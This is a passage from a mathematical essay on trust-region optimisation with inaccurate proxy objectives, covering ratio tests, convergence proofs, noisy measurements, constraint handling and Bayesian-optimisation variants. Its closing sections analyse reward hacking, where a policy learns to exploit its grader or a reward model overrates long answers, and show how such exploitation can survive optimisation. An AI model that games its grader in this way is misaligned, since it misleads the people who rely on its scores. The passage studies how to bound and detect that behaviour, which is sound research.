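| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −16 | −1.45 | Rejected |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −6.25 | −12.5 | Rejected |
| 2 | 1.25 | None | 0 | | | Stop |

At x = 2, the true optimum, no point within the radius of 1.25 has a higher proxy value, so the run stops there. An unchecked search would have ended at x = 6.

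However, three of the four trials were outside the feasible set. The ratio test protects the final answer but not the trials. In a simulation, a bad trial wastes only computing time. But Bunin's algorithm applies each trial point to a working industrial plant, so the plant has to run at a harmful setting before the algorithm can detect the harm.

Several changes would have avoided some or all of the bad trials. The simplest is to store past measurements, so that the optimiser does not try x = 6 twice. Another is to enlarge the region only when the step reaches its boundary, as Maldonado and colleagues do. The accepted step had a length of 1 inside a radius of 2.5, so it gave no evidence about the proxy beyond x = 2, yet the rule doubled the radius to 5. A *step-driven* rule bases the new radius on the length of the step. With a new radius of twice that length, the run would have stopped after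 the second trial. A starting radius of 1 would have led straight to x = 2 without any infeasible trial, but only because this proxy is so good near the starting point.

If the feasible set is known, the optimiser can restrict every trial to it. *Finite element model updating for structural applications* (Girardi, Padovani and colleagues, 2018) does this to calibrate computer models of historical buildings. It adjusts properties such as the stiffness and density of the masonry until the model vibrates at the frequencies that sensors recorded. Each property has a plausible range, so the feasible set is a box, and the optimiser searches only the part of the trust region inside that box. In the worked run, the same restriction would have made x = 2 the first and only trial.

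Maldonado and colleagues used the ratio test on a proxy that was less accurate far from its centre. They wanted to know how far a power grid could swing after a fault when the mix of electrical loads is uncertain. An earlier method built one quadratic approximation at the middle of the uncertain range and used its highest and lowest values as the limits of the swing. Those limits can be badly wrong if the grid's response is strongly nonlinear. The trust-region version builds a new approximation after every accepted step. For one generator's frequency, it took up to three rounds to approximate the response accurately.

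### Why the search approaches a stationary point

The convergence theorem assumes exact measurements and places conditions on the objective, the proxy and the step.

- The true objective f is twice continuously differentiable and has an upper bound, and its curvature is bounded, so its slope cannot change arbitrarily fast.
- Each proxy g_k also has bounded curvature within its region, and at the centre it has the same value and slope as f.
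- Each trial step raises the proxy by at least ½κs min(s/H, Δ_k), where s is the steepness of the slope at the centre, H is a bound on the proxy's curvature and κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The last condition is easy to meet. It asks only for a fixed fraction of the gain from moving straight uphill until the proxy stops rising or the region ends. If all the conditions hold, the slope of f at the successive centres tends to zero:

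lim ‖∇f(x_k)‖ = 0

The main idea of the proof is that the proxy's error shrinks faster than its predicted gain. Suppose that the slope of f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Since f and the proxy have the same value and slope at the centre, at a distance Δ they can differ by at most ½(L + H)Δ². The predicted gain in a small region is at least ½κsΔ. Dividing the error by the predicted gain gives

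|ρ − 1| ≤ (L + H)Δ/(κs)

This means that the optimiser is certain to accept the step whenever

Δ ≤ κ(1 − η₁)s/(L + H)

At x = 1 in the example, s = 2 and L = 2. Suppose a proxy has the correct value and slope there but only a quarter of the curvature, so that H = 0.5. With η₁ = 1/4 and κ close to 1, the bound guarantees acceptance for any radius up to about 0.6. The bound is conservative, since steps of up to 1.6 would pass.

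Now suppose the slope never fell below some fixed positive value. Replacing η₁ with η₂ in the bound gives a radius below which the optimiser never shrinks the region, so the radius could not fall to zero. The optimiser would then accept infinitely many steps, each raising f by at least some fixed amount. This is impossible because f has an upper bound, so the slope must come arbitrarily close to zero. A further argument shows that the slope converges to zero.

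The guarantee can be slow to take effect. The number of rounds needed to bring the slope below ε is at most proportional to 1/ε², so a tenfold reduction in slope could require a hundred times as many rounds. Rieussec and Bastin note that no method using only values and slopes can do better in the worst case.

The search may also stop at a stationary point that is not the highest peak. Maldonado and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their application, though they saw no sign of it. At the edge of a feasible set, a point can be stationary even if f still slopes upwards there. Girardi and colleagues therefore test for stationarity by taking a step up the slope, moving the result back to the nearest feasible point, and checking whether it differs from the starting point. If the feasible set in the example ended at 1.5, that end point would pass the check, because a step up the slope would leave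 the set and be moved back to 1.5.

### When the slopes disagree

The theorem doesn't hold for every proxy, even though the ratio test can be applied to any of them. Suppose the true objective is f = x and the proxy is g = y, where x and y are independent variables. From any centre, the optimiser proposes a step of length Δ in the y direction. The proxy predicts a gain of Δ but the actual gain is zero, so the ratio is zero at every radius. The optimiser therefore rejects every step and keeps shrinking the region, although increasing x would raise f immediately. The true objective never falls, but the optimiser is stuck at a point that isn't stationary.

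This failure is at least visible in the record of rejections, but the nail factory can fail without any rejections. Suppose it starts from a = b = 0 and uses the ratio test with nail count a as its proxy and a + b as the true value. Each step raises a and leaves b at zero, so the proxy and the true value rise by the same amount and every ratio is 1. The search stops when the steel runs out at a = √2, although moving along the steel limit towards the best mould would immediately raise the true value. Ratios of 1 therefore show only that the proxy matched changes in the true value along the path taken.

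For very small steps in the direction of the proxy's slope, the ratio approaches

(‖∇f‖/‖∇g‖) cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two slopes. A proxy with a somewhat wrong slope can therefore make progress for a while. But near a stationary point of f, the slope of f becomes small while that of the proxy need not, so the ratio falls below η₁ and the search stalls. With the earlier proxy 2x and a threshold of 1/4, the optimiser rejects every step to the right from x = 1.75 onwards, although f rises until x = 2.

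### Correcting the proxy at each centre

If someone can measure the slope of the true objective, there is a simple repair. Given any smooth proxy g, use

g_k(x) = g(x) + [f(x_k) − g(x_k)] + [∇f(x_k) − ∇g(x_k)]ᵀ(x − x_k)

The first bracket corrects the value at the centre and the second corrects the slope. The optimiser recomputes both after every accepted step. Matching the true objective's value and slope at the centre is called first-order consistency, and Alexandrov and colleagues required it in their 1998 trust-region framework for engineering design. Girardi and colleagues need the slope correction because their simplified building model gives the right value at the centre but not necessarily the right slope.

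The correction replaces the proxy's slope at the centre with the slope of f, and keeps only how the proxy's slope changes with distance from the centre. A linear proxy such as nail count has a constant slope, so the corrected proxy is just the straight-line approximation of f. Correcting a learned model is therefore worthwhile only if its curvature contains useful information.

Control engineers have long used a similar correction, called *modifier adaptation*, to run industrial plants. They start with an inaccurate model of the plant, correct its slope at the current setting, find the best setting according to the corrected model, apply it to the plant, and then repeat the process. If the procedure converges, it converges to a stationary point of the plant's true performance. Bunin points out that convergence is not guaranteed, because the basic method does not limit the search or the damage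 from one bad round.

The running example shows how it can fail. Suppose we ignore the feasible set and use the model g(x) = −x²/4, which has a quarter of the curvature of f. Correcting the model's slope at x = 1 puts its peak at x = 5. Correcting the slope there moves the peak to x = −7, and the next round moves it to x = 29. Each round triples the distance from the true peak at x = 2, even though the corrected slope is exactly right every time.

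Bunin's solution is to search only within a trust region, test each setting with the ratio, and return to the last accepted setting after a failure. In the example, the radius starts at 5 and halves after each rejection. The optimiser rejects x = 5 and x = 3.5, accepts x = 2.25 with a ratio of 0.44, and then approaches the peak. The full convergence theorem applies to this version.

It does not apply to every version that engineers use. A common variant blends each new correction with the previous one to avoid overcorrecting, so the slopes no longer match. Bunin thinks existing theory for trust-region models with memory might cover this case. He also stresses that real plants provide neither exact values nor exact slopes.

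### When only values are available

Estimating slopes by changing each variable in turn takes one measurement at the centre plus one for each variable, so a design with 200 variables needs 201 measurements every time the centre moves. Many objectives are also too irregular at small scales for these estimates to be accurate.

*Fully linear models* relax the requirement. The proxy's slope need not be right at the centre, as long as its error shrinks with the region. For a radius Δ, the definition requires constants κ₁ and κ₂ such that

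error in the slope at the centre ≤ κ₁Δ, and error in the value anywhere in the region ≤ κ₂Δ²

The value error still shrinks with the square of the radius, as required for the convergence proof. One way to build such a model is to measure f at a few well-spread points in the region and fit a simple function through them. For f(x) = 4x − x², the line through the values at x = 1 and x = 1 + Δ has a slope of 2 − Δ, while the true slope at x = 1 is 2. The slope error is Δ, and the value error within the region is at most 2Δ². Halving the radius and measuring again halves the slope error and quarters the maximum value error.

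Another danger is that a poor model can be flat where the true objective is not. At x = 1.5 with a radius of 1, the line goes through f(1.5) = 3.75 and f(2.5) = 3.75, so its slope is zero. An optimiser that relied on this line would treat x = 1.5 as stationary, although the true slope there is 1. The fitted slope rises to 0.5 with a radius of 0.5 and to 0.75 with a radius of 0.25.

Derivative-free methods therefore link the radius to the proxy's slope. In one rule that Rieussec and Bastin describe, the optimiser may enlarge the region only if the ratio is good and the radius is at most ζ times that slope, where ζ is a constant the user chooses. If the radius is larger, the optimiser shrinks it even after a successful step. The optimiser can then treat a small slope as evidence of a stationary point only when the radius is small too.

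### What a radius rule must satisfy

Researchers have proposed many ways to resize the region, usually with a separate proof for each. Rieussec and Bastin replace these with general conditions on the radius itself:

- Lower bound: Δ_k ≥ (c/M_k) × (the least steep slope at any centre so far)
- Contraction: Δ_{k+1} ≤ γΔ_k after a ratio below a fixed threshold, with γ < 1
- Capped expansion: Δ_{k+1} ≤ ΓΔ_k after a ratio at or above that threshold, with Γ > 1

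Here c is a positive constant and M_k is a running bound on the curvature. The lower bound and contraction are enough to make the slope tend to zero if the theorem's other conditions hold and the proxies' curvature stays bounded. Adding the cap on expansion gives the 1/ε² limit on the number of rounds.

Each condition prevents a different failure. Suppose a cautious user starts with a radius of 0.1 and halves it every round, even after successes. The steps add up to at most 0.2, so a search from x = 1 can never pass x = 1.2, however good its ratios are. This schedule violates the lower bound. If the radius does not shrink after a rejection and the proxy stays the same, the optimiser can propose the same point forever. If one success allowed the radius to grow a millionfold, the optimiser might need twenty halvings to return to a useful size, each after a failed trial that could be far outside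 the feasible set.

Rieussec and Bastin show that five families of rules meet the lower bound, including the fixed factors of the basic algorithm, step-driven rules and the rule that links radius to slope. Another family is *retrospective*. After an accepted step, a retrospective rule builds the proxy for the new centre and compares the gain this proxy gives for the step just taken with the actual gain. If the two gains match poorly, the rule shrinks the region before the next trial. This makes sense when each round changes the proxy substantially, because the next step will rely on the new proxy, not the one that passed the original test.

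The conditions don't determine what the radius does in the long run. Rieussec and Bastin (2026) show in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part II* that, near a well-behaved solution, fixed-factor rules keep the radius away from zero, while rules that link it to the slope drive it to zero. Somebody auditing a run can therefore treat a vanishing radius as part of the design if the method is derivative-free, but with fixed factors and supposedly exact slopes, it suggests that the proxy's slope or the measurements are wrong.

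Linking the radius to the slope can also slow the last stage of the search. For f(x) = 4x − x², the distance from any point to the peak is half the size of the slope at that point. If ζ is less than a half, the region is therefore always too small to reach the peak in one step, however close the optimiser gets. Flatter peaks require a larger ζ, and nobody knows in advance how flat the solution will be. Rieussec and Bastin prove that no fixed ζ avoids this problem in every case. The function sin(x)/x has infinitely many solutions, and no value of ζ is large enough for all of them.

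The second paper also covers points that have zero slope but are not peaks, such as the saddle between two hills. An optimiser can escape these points if its rule responds to curvature as well as slope, but the worst-case number of rounds then grows with 1/ε³.

### Counting successes instead of computing a ratio

Some popular methods resize the region without using predicted gains. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of these, TuRBO, for objectives that take a lot of resources to measure and have no available slope. Its proxy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values at each point. The trust region is a box around the best point so far, longer in directions where the model varies more slowly.

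A batch of trials counts as a success if at least one trial beats the best value so far. After three successes in a row, TuRBO doubles the base side length of the box. It halves that length when the number of failures in a row reaches the number of variables divided by the batch size, rounded up. If every variable has a range of length 1, the base side length starts at 0.8 and cannot exceed 1.6. If it falls below 1/128, TuRBO abandons the box and starts a new search elsewhere. With 14 variables and one trial at a time, it takes 98 failures in a row to get from the starting size to a restart.

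These counters measure progress rather than the proxy's accuracy. If a proxy predicts a gain of 100 and the actual gain is 0.1, the ratio is 0.001 and the usual algorithm shrinks the region, but TuRBO counts a success and doubles the box after two more like it. Near a peak, even an accurate proxy leads to many failures because there is little left to gain. TuRBO also doesn't meet Rieussec and Bastin's contraction condition, since it can keep the same box through a long series of failures.

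The counters suit the way TuRBO chooses its trials. It draws a random function from those that are plausible under the model and tries that function's best point. Such a trial is partly exploration, so a single disappointing result is weak evidence against the model. Eriksson and colleagues support the method with experiments, not a convergence theorem. On a robot-control task with 14 variables, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, compared with a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000 trials for an earlier method.

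Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether a proxy predicts better when it covers a small region. On the robot task, they fitted one Gaussian process to 4,000 points from 20 small boxes, and a separate one to the 200 points in each box. The separate models predicted new points better in all 50 repetitions, even though each had far less data. But good local models do not show where the best region is. When they restarted TuRBO 50 times on a task that plans a rover's route, the searches ended far apart and at solutions of varying quality.

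Recent papers still use the counters. In *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fit simulated markets to real prices and expand a region after three successes in a row. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) keeps TuRBO's limits on the size of the box but halves it only after at least four failed trials.

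*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) counts a step as a success only if the new score beats the old best by more than 0.1% of the old best's absolute value. This filters out trivial gains, but the required gain depends on where the scale's zero is. If the best score is 4, a new one must exceed 4.004. Adding 1,000 to every score raises the required gain from 0.004 to 1.004, although the problem is the same. The ratio test avoids this because it uses only differences between scores.

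## When the convergence guarantee survives an unreliable objective

The convergence theorem for the ratio test assumes that every trial point has a true value that can be measured exactly. In practice, simulations crash, measurements are noisy, and a reward model is often used in place of the human judgement it imitates. Part of the guarantee usually survives, but how much depends on the type of failure.

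### Trial points without a meaningful value

*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints by what an optimiser can learn from breaking them. A constraint is *relaxable* if the objective's value is still meaningful at points that violate it. A budget is usually relaxable, because a simulator can work out how a design would perform even if it is too expensive to build. The optimiser may then pass through points that exceed the budget, as long as its final point is within it. An unrelaxable constraint must hold at every point the optimiser visits.

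A *hidden constraint* is one that nobody has given to the optimiser. Violating it usually causes a crash, but Le Digabel and Wild warn that a violation can also go unnoticed. The earliest published case they know of is a condenser design problem from 1967. The equations were justified only if the Reynolds number, which describes how turbulent a flow is, came out high enough, so the designers had to check it after each calculation. Without that check, they could have trusted an ordinary-looking result from equations that did not apply.

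The ratio test gives no protection when the measurement shares the proxy's error. In the earlier worked run, the optimiser rejected the step from x = 1 to x = 6, which is outside the feasible set, because the measured value there was −12. If the measurement had shared the proxy's error and returned 15, the ratio would have been exactly 1, and the optimiser would have accepted the step. A crash is easier to deal with because the optimiser can detect that the trial failed.

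### Rejecting infeasible points

The simplest response to a crash is the *extreme barrier*, which gives the failed point a value of minus infinity. The optimiser then rejects the point and shrinks the region, as it does after any unsuccessful step. If all other measurements are exact, the true objective still cannot fall below its starting value. But the convergence theorem no longer applies, because it requires a smooth objective and this one drops to minus infinity at the edge of the feasible set.

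Suppose the nail factory's proxy is now perfect, so that the optimiser maximises the true value a + b, but any mould with a² + b² above 2 fails because there is too little steel to fill it. The factory starts from a = 1, b = 0. Every trial step goes in the direction that raises a + b fastest, so a and b increase by equal amounts. With the usual halving and doubling of the radius, the search closes in on a = 1.37, b = 0.37, where the steel runs out and the value is 1.73. Any further step in the same direction, however short, needs more steel than there is, so the radius shrinks towards zero.

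This is not a stationary point of the constrained problem, because moving along the steel limit would raise the value by about 0.71 per unit of distance at first and would eventually lead to the best mould, which is worth 2. The radius has collapsed even though the proxy has no error, and an auditor could easily mistake the collapse for convergence.

According to Le Digabel and Wild, the optimisation package NOMAD uses the extreme barrier for hidden constraints. NOMAD is less likely to get stuck in this way because it tries points in several directions instead of relying on a single step. Another package, SNOBFIT, gives a failed point an artificial value based on its neighbours. This avoids the cliff, but the value is a guess, not a measurement of the true objective at that point.

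### Keeping every step inside a known set

If the factory knows its steel limit, it can build the limit into the search for each step instead of discovering it through failures. Schwertner and Sobral (2025) prove convergence for such a method in *A derivative-free trust-region approach for Low Order-Value Optimization problems*. They assume that the feasible set is closed and convex, and that the nearest feasible point to any given point is easy to compute. Their method minimises the smallest of several functions, which is ordinary optimisation when there is only one function.

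Let P(z) be the point of Ω nearest to z. For a maximisation problem, their measure of how far the centre x is from being stationary is

π = ‖P(x + ∇g(x)) − x‖

where g is the local proxy. This is the check that Girardi and colleagues use for historical buildings, turned into a number. At the mould where the radius collapsed, π is 0.37. At the best mould it is zero, because a step up the slope leads straight out of the set and the nearest feasible point is the mould itself.

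Schwertner and Sobral show that the radius cannot collapse while π stays at or above some ε > 0. It always remains at least

min{Δ₀, τ min[ε/κ, (1 − η₁)ε/c, βε, 1]}

where Δ₀ is the initial radius, τ the shrinking factor and η₁ the ratio below which the region shrinks. The constants κ and c depend on the curvature and the accuracy of the proxy, and β is a setting that limits how widely the method may space its sample points when π is small. It follows that π gets arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, a radius of 0.75 is enough to take the factory from the stuck mould to the best one in a single step.

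The convex hull of past designs is a closed convex set too, so engineers can use the same method with it. The search ends at a point stationary within the hull, but the true objective may rise just outside it. The proof also doesn't cover hidden constraints inside the set, because it assumes the objective is smooth there.

Another way to keep the search inside the allowed region is to add a term that falls steeply near the boundary. If every variable must be positive, one can maximise f(x) + μ Σ log xᵢ, where μ is a small positive weight. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as xᵢ approaches zero, so the search stays inside without a sudden jump in the objective. But the basic theorem assumes that curvature has a fixed limit, and the curvature of this term, μ/xᵢ², grows without limit near the boundary. With μ = 0.01, it is 1 at xᵢ = 0.1 and 10,000 at xᵢ = 0.001.

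*Complexity of trust-region methods with potentially unbounded Hessian approximations* (Leconte and Orban, 2025) reviews how fast the proxies' curvature can grow without losing the convergence guarantee. Convergence is guaranteed if the sum of 1/(1 + B_k) over all rounds is infinite, where B_k is the largest curvature of any proxy up to round k. The sum is infinite if curvature grows by a constant amount per round, but finite if it doubles every round. The paper cites an example by Toint in which the sum is finite and trust-region methods may not converge.

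Even when curvature grows slowly enough for the guarantee to hold, convergence can take many more rounds. Leconte and Orban prove that if curvature grows like the number of accepted steps raised to the power p, with p below 1, reaching a slope of ε can take a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε^(2/(1−p)). With p = 1/2, reaching a slope ten times smaller can take ten thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many when curvature is constant.

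### Filters and restoration

When a constraint is relaxable, the optimiser can pass through points that violate it. It must then compare points that score well but break the constraint with points that score lower but satisfy it. A penalty for violations would need a weight, and the right weight is hard to know in advance. Fletcher and Leyffer avoided choosing a weight by using a *filter*, a list of pairs that each record a constraint violation and an objective value. The optimiser may accept a trial point only if, compared with each pair on the list, it has either a smaller violation or a higher value, by at least a small margin.

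Suppose the factory can buy extra steel during its trials but must finish without it. The violation is the amount by which a² + b² exceeds 2. The list starts with the stuck mould, which has a violation of 0 and a value of 1.73. A mould with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has a violation of 0.5 and a value of 2, so it passes because its value is higher. The next trial, a = 1.1 and b = 1, improves on both numbers, with a violation of 0.21 and a value of 2.1. A mould with a = 1.4 and b = 0.6 then fails because its violation of 0.32 is larger than 0.21 and its value of 2 is lower than 2.1.

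The filter alone would also accept a mould far over the steel limit if its value were high enough, so these methods set a ceiling on the violation. They also need a *restoration step* for when the trust region has become too small to contain any point that satisfies the approximated constraints. Restoration ignores the objective and reduces the violation until the ordinary search can resume. From a = 1.1 and b = 1, the nearest mould within the steel limit has a = 1.05 and b = 0.95. Its value is 1.998, and the factory is now past the point where outright rejection left it stuck.

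Under the usual assumptions, such a search either approaches a feasible stationary point or gets stuck during restoration, at a point where no small move reduces the constraint violation. It can get stuck even when feasible points exist elsewhere.

Eason and Biegler adapted the filter to engineering models that combine known equations with a slow simulation. They introduce a variable y for the simulation's output and use a fast proxy to predict it within the trust region. The violation is the mismatch between y and what the simulation returns. In the earlier example, the proxy predicted 15 at x = 6, where the true value was −12, so the violation would be 27. The optimiser therefore has to remove the proxy's error, like any other violation, before it can finish.

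Filters work only if someone can measure how far a point violates a constraint and the objective still has a meaningful value outside the feasible set. Le Digabel and Wild cite a styrene-production problem with 11 constraints that only a simulation can check. Seven meet both conditions. The other four are unrelaxable and return only a yes or a no, so the algorithm still has to reject any point that violates one of them.

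### Random noise

Noisy measurements cause trouble even at feasible points. As the region shrinks, the predicted gain shrinks with it, but the noise does not. Suppose again that f(x) = 4x − x², with the centre at x = 1 and a perfect proxy, and that each measurement can be off by up to 0.1. For a step of 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.0199, but noise can shift the measured gain by as much as 0.2. The ratio of measured to predicted gain can therefore fall anywhere between about −9 and 11. For a step of 0.5, it stays between 0.73 and 1.27. A few rejections caused by noise can therefore shrink the region until the test is little better than chance.

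Sun and Nocedal (2022), in *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, repair the test by adding the same allowance to both parts of the ratio:

ρ = (measured gain + rε_f)/(predicted gain + rε_f), with r = 2/(1 − c₂)

Here ε_f is the largest possible error in a measured value and c₂ is the ratio above which the region grows. With c₂ = 1/2, r equals 4. For the step of 0.01, the relaxed ratio stays between 0.52 and 1.48, so the optimiser always accepts the step and enlarges the region. The optimiser no longer treats a tiny step as a failure when noise hides its gain, and the region grows until the gains can be distinguished from the noise.

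Their main theorem allows measured values to be wrong by up to ε_f and measured slopes by up to ε_g. It keeps the exact theorem's limits on curvature and its upper bound, which now applies to the values measured during the run. Each step must gain at least as much on the proxy as the best step straight up the measured slope within the region.

The search then returns infinitely often to points where

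‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ (r + 1)ε_g + β/2, with β = √[(rε_g)² + 8νr²(1/c₀ − 1)Mε_f]

In this formula, c₀ is the ratio needed for acceptance, ν is the factor by which the radius grows or shrinks, and M = (L + L_B)/2, where L bounds how much the slope of f changes per unit of distance and L_B bounds the proxies' curvature. The search is guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of stationary points, whose size depends on ε_g and the square root of ε_f.

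With their usual settings (c₀ = 0.1, ν = 2) and a negligible slope error, the bound is 24√(Mε_f). In the example M = 2, so noise of 0.1 gives a bound of 10.7. The slope never exceeds 4 in the feasible set, so this bound rules out no feasible point. A bound of about 0.11 would require noise of 0.00001. Sun and Nocedal acknowledge that the bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible error in every round. On a test problem with 200 variables, the slopes they reached were less than 1/40 of the bound at every noise level and varied with the noise roughly as the formula predicts.

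The attainable slope is proportional to the square root of the measurement error. Averaging n independent measurements divides the random error by √n, so it divides the attainable slope by only the fourth root of n. Making the slope ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many measurements per point.

The relaxed test also gives up the simplest protection against reward hacking, because with these settings an accepted step can lower the measured value by up to 3.6ε_f and the true value by up to 5.6ε_f. Such losses can accumulate when the measured slope has the wrong sign. Sun and Nocedal's second theorem limits the total loss. After the search first reaches the neighbourhood, the true objective never falls more than a fixed amount below its lowest value anywhere in that neighbourhood. The theorem does not compare the true objective with its value at the reference point.

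In the experiments, both the old test and the relaxed test had trouble-free runs, and the old one sometimes settled more smoothly because its radius shrank. In one case where the old test failed badly, the search started 1,000 units from the solution on a very gentle slope, with an initial radius of 1. The first step offered an improvement of about 0.02, but noise could change the measured difference by 0.2. The old test shrank the region until the search made almost no progress, while the relaxed test made steady progress.

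Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, conclude that relaxing the test brings little theoretical advantage when errors have a fixed bound. They prove that the ordinary test also reaches slopes of the order of √(Lε_f) + ε_g. However, their proof assumes that the initial radius is large enough compared with the noise, and it covers only slopes large enough to be distinguished from the noise. The failed run started on a slope about as small as that limit, so it does not contradict the proof. Anybody who keeps the ordinary test should start with a large radius and keep it above the size at which noise determines the result.

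Measurements of the constraints can also be noisy. *A Trust-Region Algorithm for Noisy Equality Constrained Optimization* (2024) adds a second allowance to the ratio to account for these errors and proves a similar lower limit on the radius.

If the user can get more accurate measurements, the neighbourhood can shrink to a point. Berahas and colleagues show that the search can make the slope as small as desired if the error in the values shrinks with the square of the radius, Δ², and the error in the slopes shrinks with Δ. The value error must also be small enough relative to the acceptance rule. If the noise is independent, the user needs 16 times as many measurements each time the radius halves.

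### Models that are accurate only some of the time

A proxy fitted to a random sample may be accurate in one round and inaccurate in the next. In *First- and Second-Order High Probability Complexity Bounds for Trust-Region Methods*, Cao, Berahas and Scheinberg (2023) study how often it has to be accurate. They call a proxy sufficiently accurate if the error in its slope is at most ε_g + κΔ, and assume that this happens with probability at least p in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

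If the measured values have no noise and there is no ε_g, any p above one half is enough. When the region is small compared with the slope, an accurate model leads to a successful step, which doubles the radius, while an inaccurate model may lead to a failure, which halves it. With p = 0.6, a hundred rounds produce about 60 doublings and at most about 40 halvings, so a small region recovers. With p = 0.4, there could be 20 more halvings than doublings, which would shrink the radius by a factor of about a million. The threshold is one half because the radius grows and shrinks by the same factor. A rule that doubles the radius after a success but quarters it after a failure would need p above two thirds.

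Noise raises the requirement. With an allowance of 2ε_f in the ratio, the smallest slope that Cao and colleagues can guarantee is

K₁√[ε_f/(2p − 1)] + K₂ε_g

where K₁ and K₂ depend on the curvature and the algorithm's settings. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.6 doubles the first term, and as p approaches one half it grows without limit. Put the other way round, p must exceed one half by a margin that increases with the noise and with the accuracy the user wants.

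The guarantee holds only with some probability, which quickly approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. If T exceeds a minimum that depends on the starting value and the target, the chance of not reaching the target slope within T rounds is at most exp[−(1 − q/p)²T/2], where q is any number between the required probability and p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, this bound is 4.4% after 100 rounds and 0.2% after 200.

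This result requires fresh randomness in each round, for instance from a new sample of measurements around the centre, so it doesn't apply to a fixed reward model that ranks 80% of answer pairs correctly. The 80% is an average over pairs, whereas p is the chance that a newly built model has an accurate slope at the current centre. If the optimiser reaches a region where the fixed model overrates long answers, the model will still overrate them in the next round. The chance of an accurate slope there is zero, however many rounds are run.

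### When the proxy scores its own steps

In this theory, errors in measured values need not be random, unlike errors in the model's slope. Cao and colleagues allow a bounded error to be the same every time, or even to be chosen by an adversary. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how tight the bound is, and a learned reward model rarely comes with a bound on its error.

Suppose that nobody measures f and the proxy g scores the trial points. If g is smooth and has an upper bound, the convergence theorem applies with g in the place of f, and the search approaches a stationary point x* of the proxy. There ∇g(x*) = 0, so

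‖∇f(x*)‖ = ‖∇f(x*) − ∇g(x*)‖

The true slope at the end point is exactly as large as the error in the proxy's slope at that point. Inside a convex set, x* is the feasible point nearest to x* + ∇g(x*). Moving two points to their nearest feasible points never increases the distance between them, so

‖P(x* + ∇f(x*)) − x*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x*) − ∇g(x*)‖

Either way, the true objective is nearly stationary where the search ends if the proxy's gradient there is close to the true objective's. Low average error elsewhere does not guarantee this.

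The proxy g(x) = 4x − x² + cx has a slope that is too high by c everywhere. It peaks at x = 2 + c/2, where the true slope is −c. With c = 0.2, the search ends at x = 2.1, where the true objective is 3.99, just below its maximum of 4. With c = 3, the search still converges, but it ends at x = 3.5, outside the feasible set. The formula for f gives 1.75 there, compared with 3 at the starting point x = 1.

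A proxy with small errors in value can still have large errors in slope. If the proxy is f plus a ripple of 0.01 sin(100x), its value is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 1. It then has many stationary points between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5, including many small peaks, and a search with very short steps can stop at almost any of these peaks. In this case the damage is slight, because f is at least 3.75 throughout that range.

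For reward hacking, the change in value matters more than the slope. If e = g − f is the amount by which the proxy overestimates, then

true gain = proxy gain − (e at the end − e at the start)

Reward hacking has occurred if the proxy's overestimate of the true objective has grown by more than the proxy score has. If the proxy's error is at most ε at both the starting point and the point the optimiser chose, and the proxy score has not fallen, the true objective can have fallen by at most 2ε. This bound does not require smoothness or convergence, but it does depend on the proxy's error at the chosen point.

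Measuring f at the trial points changes what can be guaranteed, even if the proxy's slope remains biased. Berahas and colleagues separate a slope error of constant size from one that is proportional to the true slope. The proportional error disappears as the search approaches a stationary point, so it does not limit the final accuracy. But their general proof requires it to be below a fifth of the true slope, or somewhat less with common settings. For the nail count, the error is 71% of the true slope at every mould, so the proof does not cover it.

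The same reasoning applies when a second model scores the trial points. If GPT-4's scores determine which policies are accepted, the method can at best reach a stationary point of those scores. That is still an improvement over using the original reward model if GPT-4's errors are smaller there.

### Adapting the radius without any measurements

Some procedures, such as FixPO and TROLL, adjust the radius or penalty weight throughout training based on the distance between policies, without measuring the true objective. This can keep the distance within its limit, but it does not guarantee anything about f.

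To see why, suppose that the optimiser starts at x₀, sees only g, and ends at a different point x_T. The function

f(x) = g(x) − c‖x − x₀‖²

has the same value and slope as g at x₀. If c is larger than the proxy's gain divided by the squared distance from x₀ to x_T, f is lower at the end than at the start. Now let the true objective be g itself. The optimiser receives exactly the same information in both cases, so it makes the same adjustments and ends at the same point. In one case it has improved the true objective, in the other it has made it worse, and no rule for changing the radius can tell the two apart.

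The proxy 2x is, apart from a constant, an example of this with c = 1, which is why every radius above 2 did harm. Someone who knew that c could not exceed 1 could have set a safe radius from the start. That knowledge would have to come from outside the run, like the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule or the correlation in Russo's theorem.

### What a stationary point does not promise

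Even with perfect measurements, the search may stop at a low peak or a saddle. A policy's slope can also be small when its true reward is close to the minimum. Suppose a policy answers honestly with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the parameter that training adjusts, and otherwise exploits its grader. If the true reward is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for an exploit, the expected true reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). A policy that exploits the grader 99.9% of the time has a slope of just under 0.001, so it satisfies a guarantee that the slope is at most 0.001.

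An exact ratio test would never move a better policy there, but a noisy test offers less protection. Sun and Nocedal's second theorem measures losses from the lowest value in the near-stationary neighbourhood, and here that neighbourhood includes policies that almost never answer honestly. The theorem therefore does not rule out a slide from honesty to exploitation in steps whose losses are each too small to detect. Repeatedly comparing the current policy with the original could reveal the slide, because the total loss would eventually exceed the noise.

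Exploitation can also survive when every measurement is exact, because the true objective is usually an average. Suppose an update raises true quality by 0.1 on 95 of 100 prompts but teaches the policy to trick the grader on the other five, where true quality falls by 1. Average true quality rises by 0.045, so the ratio test can rightly accept the step. Later steps may lead to a stationary point where the policy still uses the trick on those five prompts.

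## Finding exploitation inside the region and repairing the proxy

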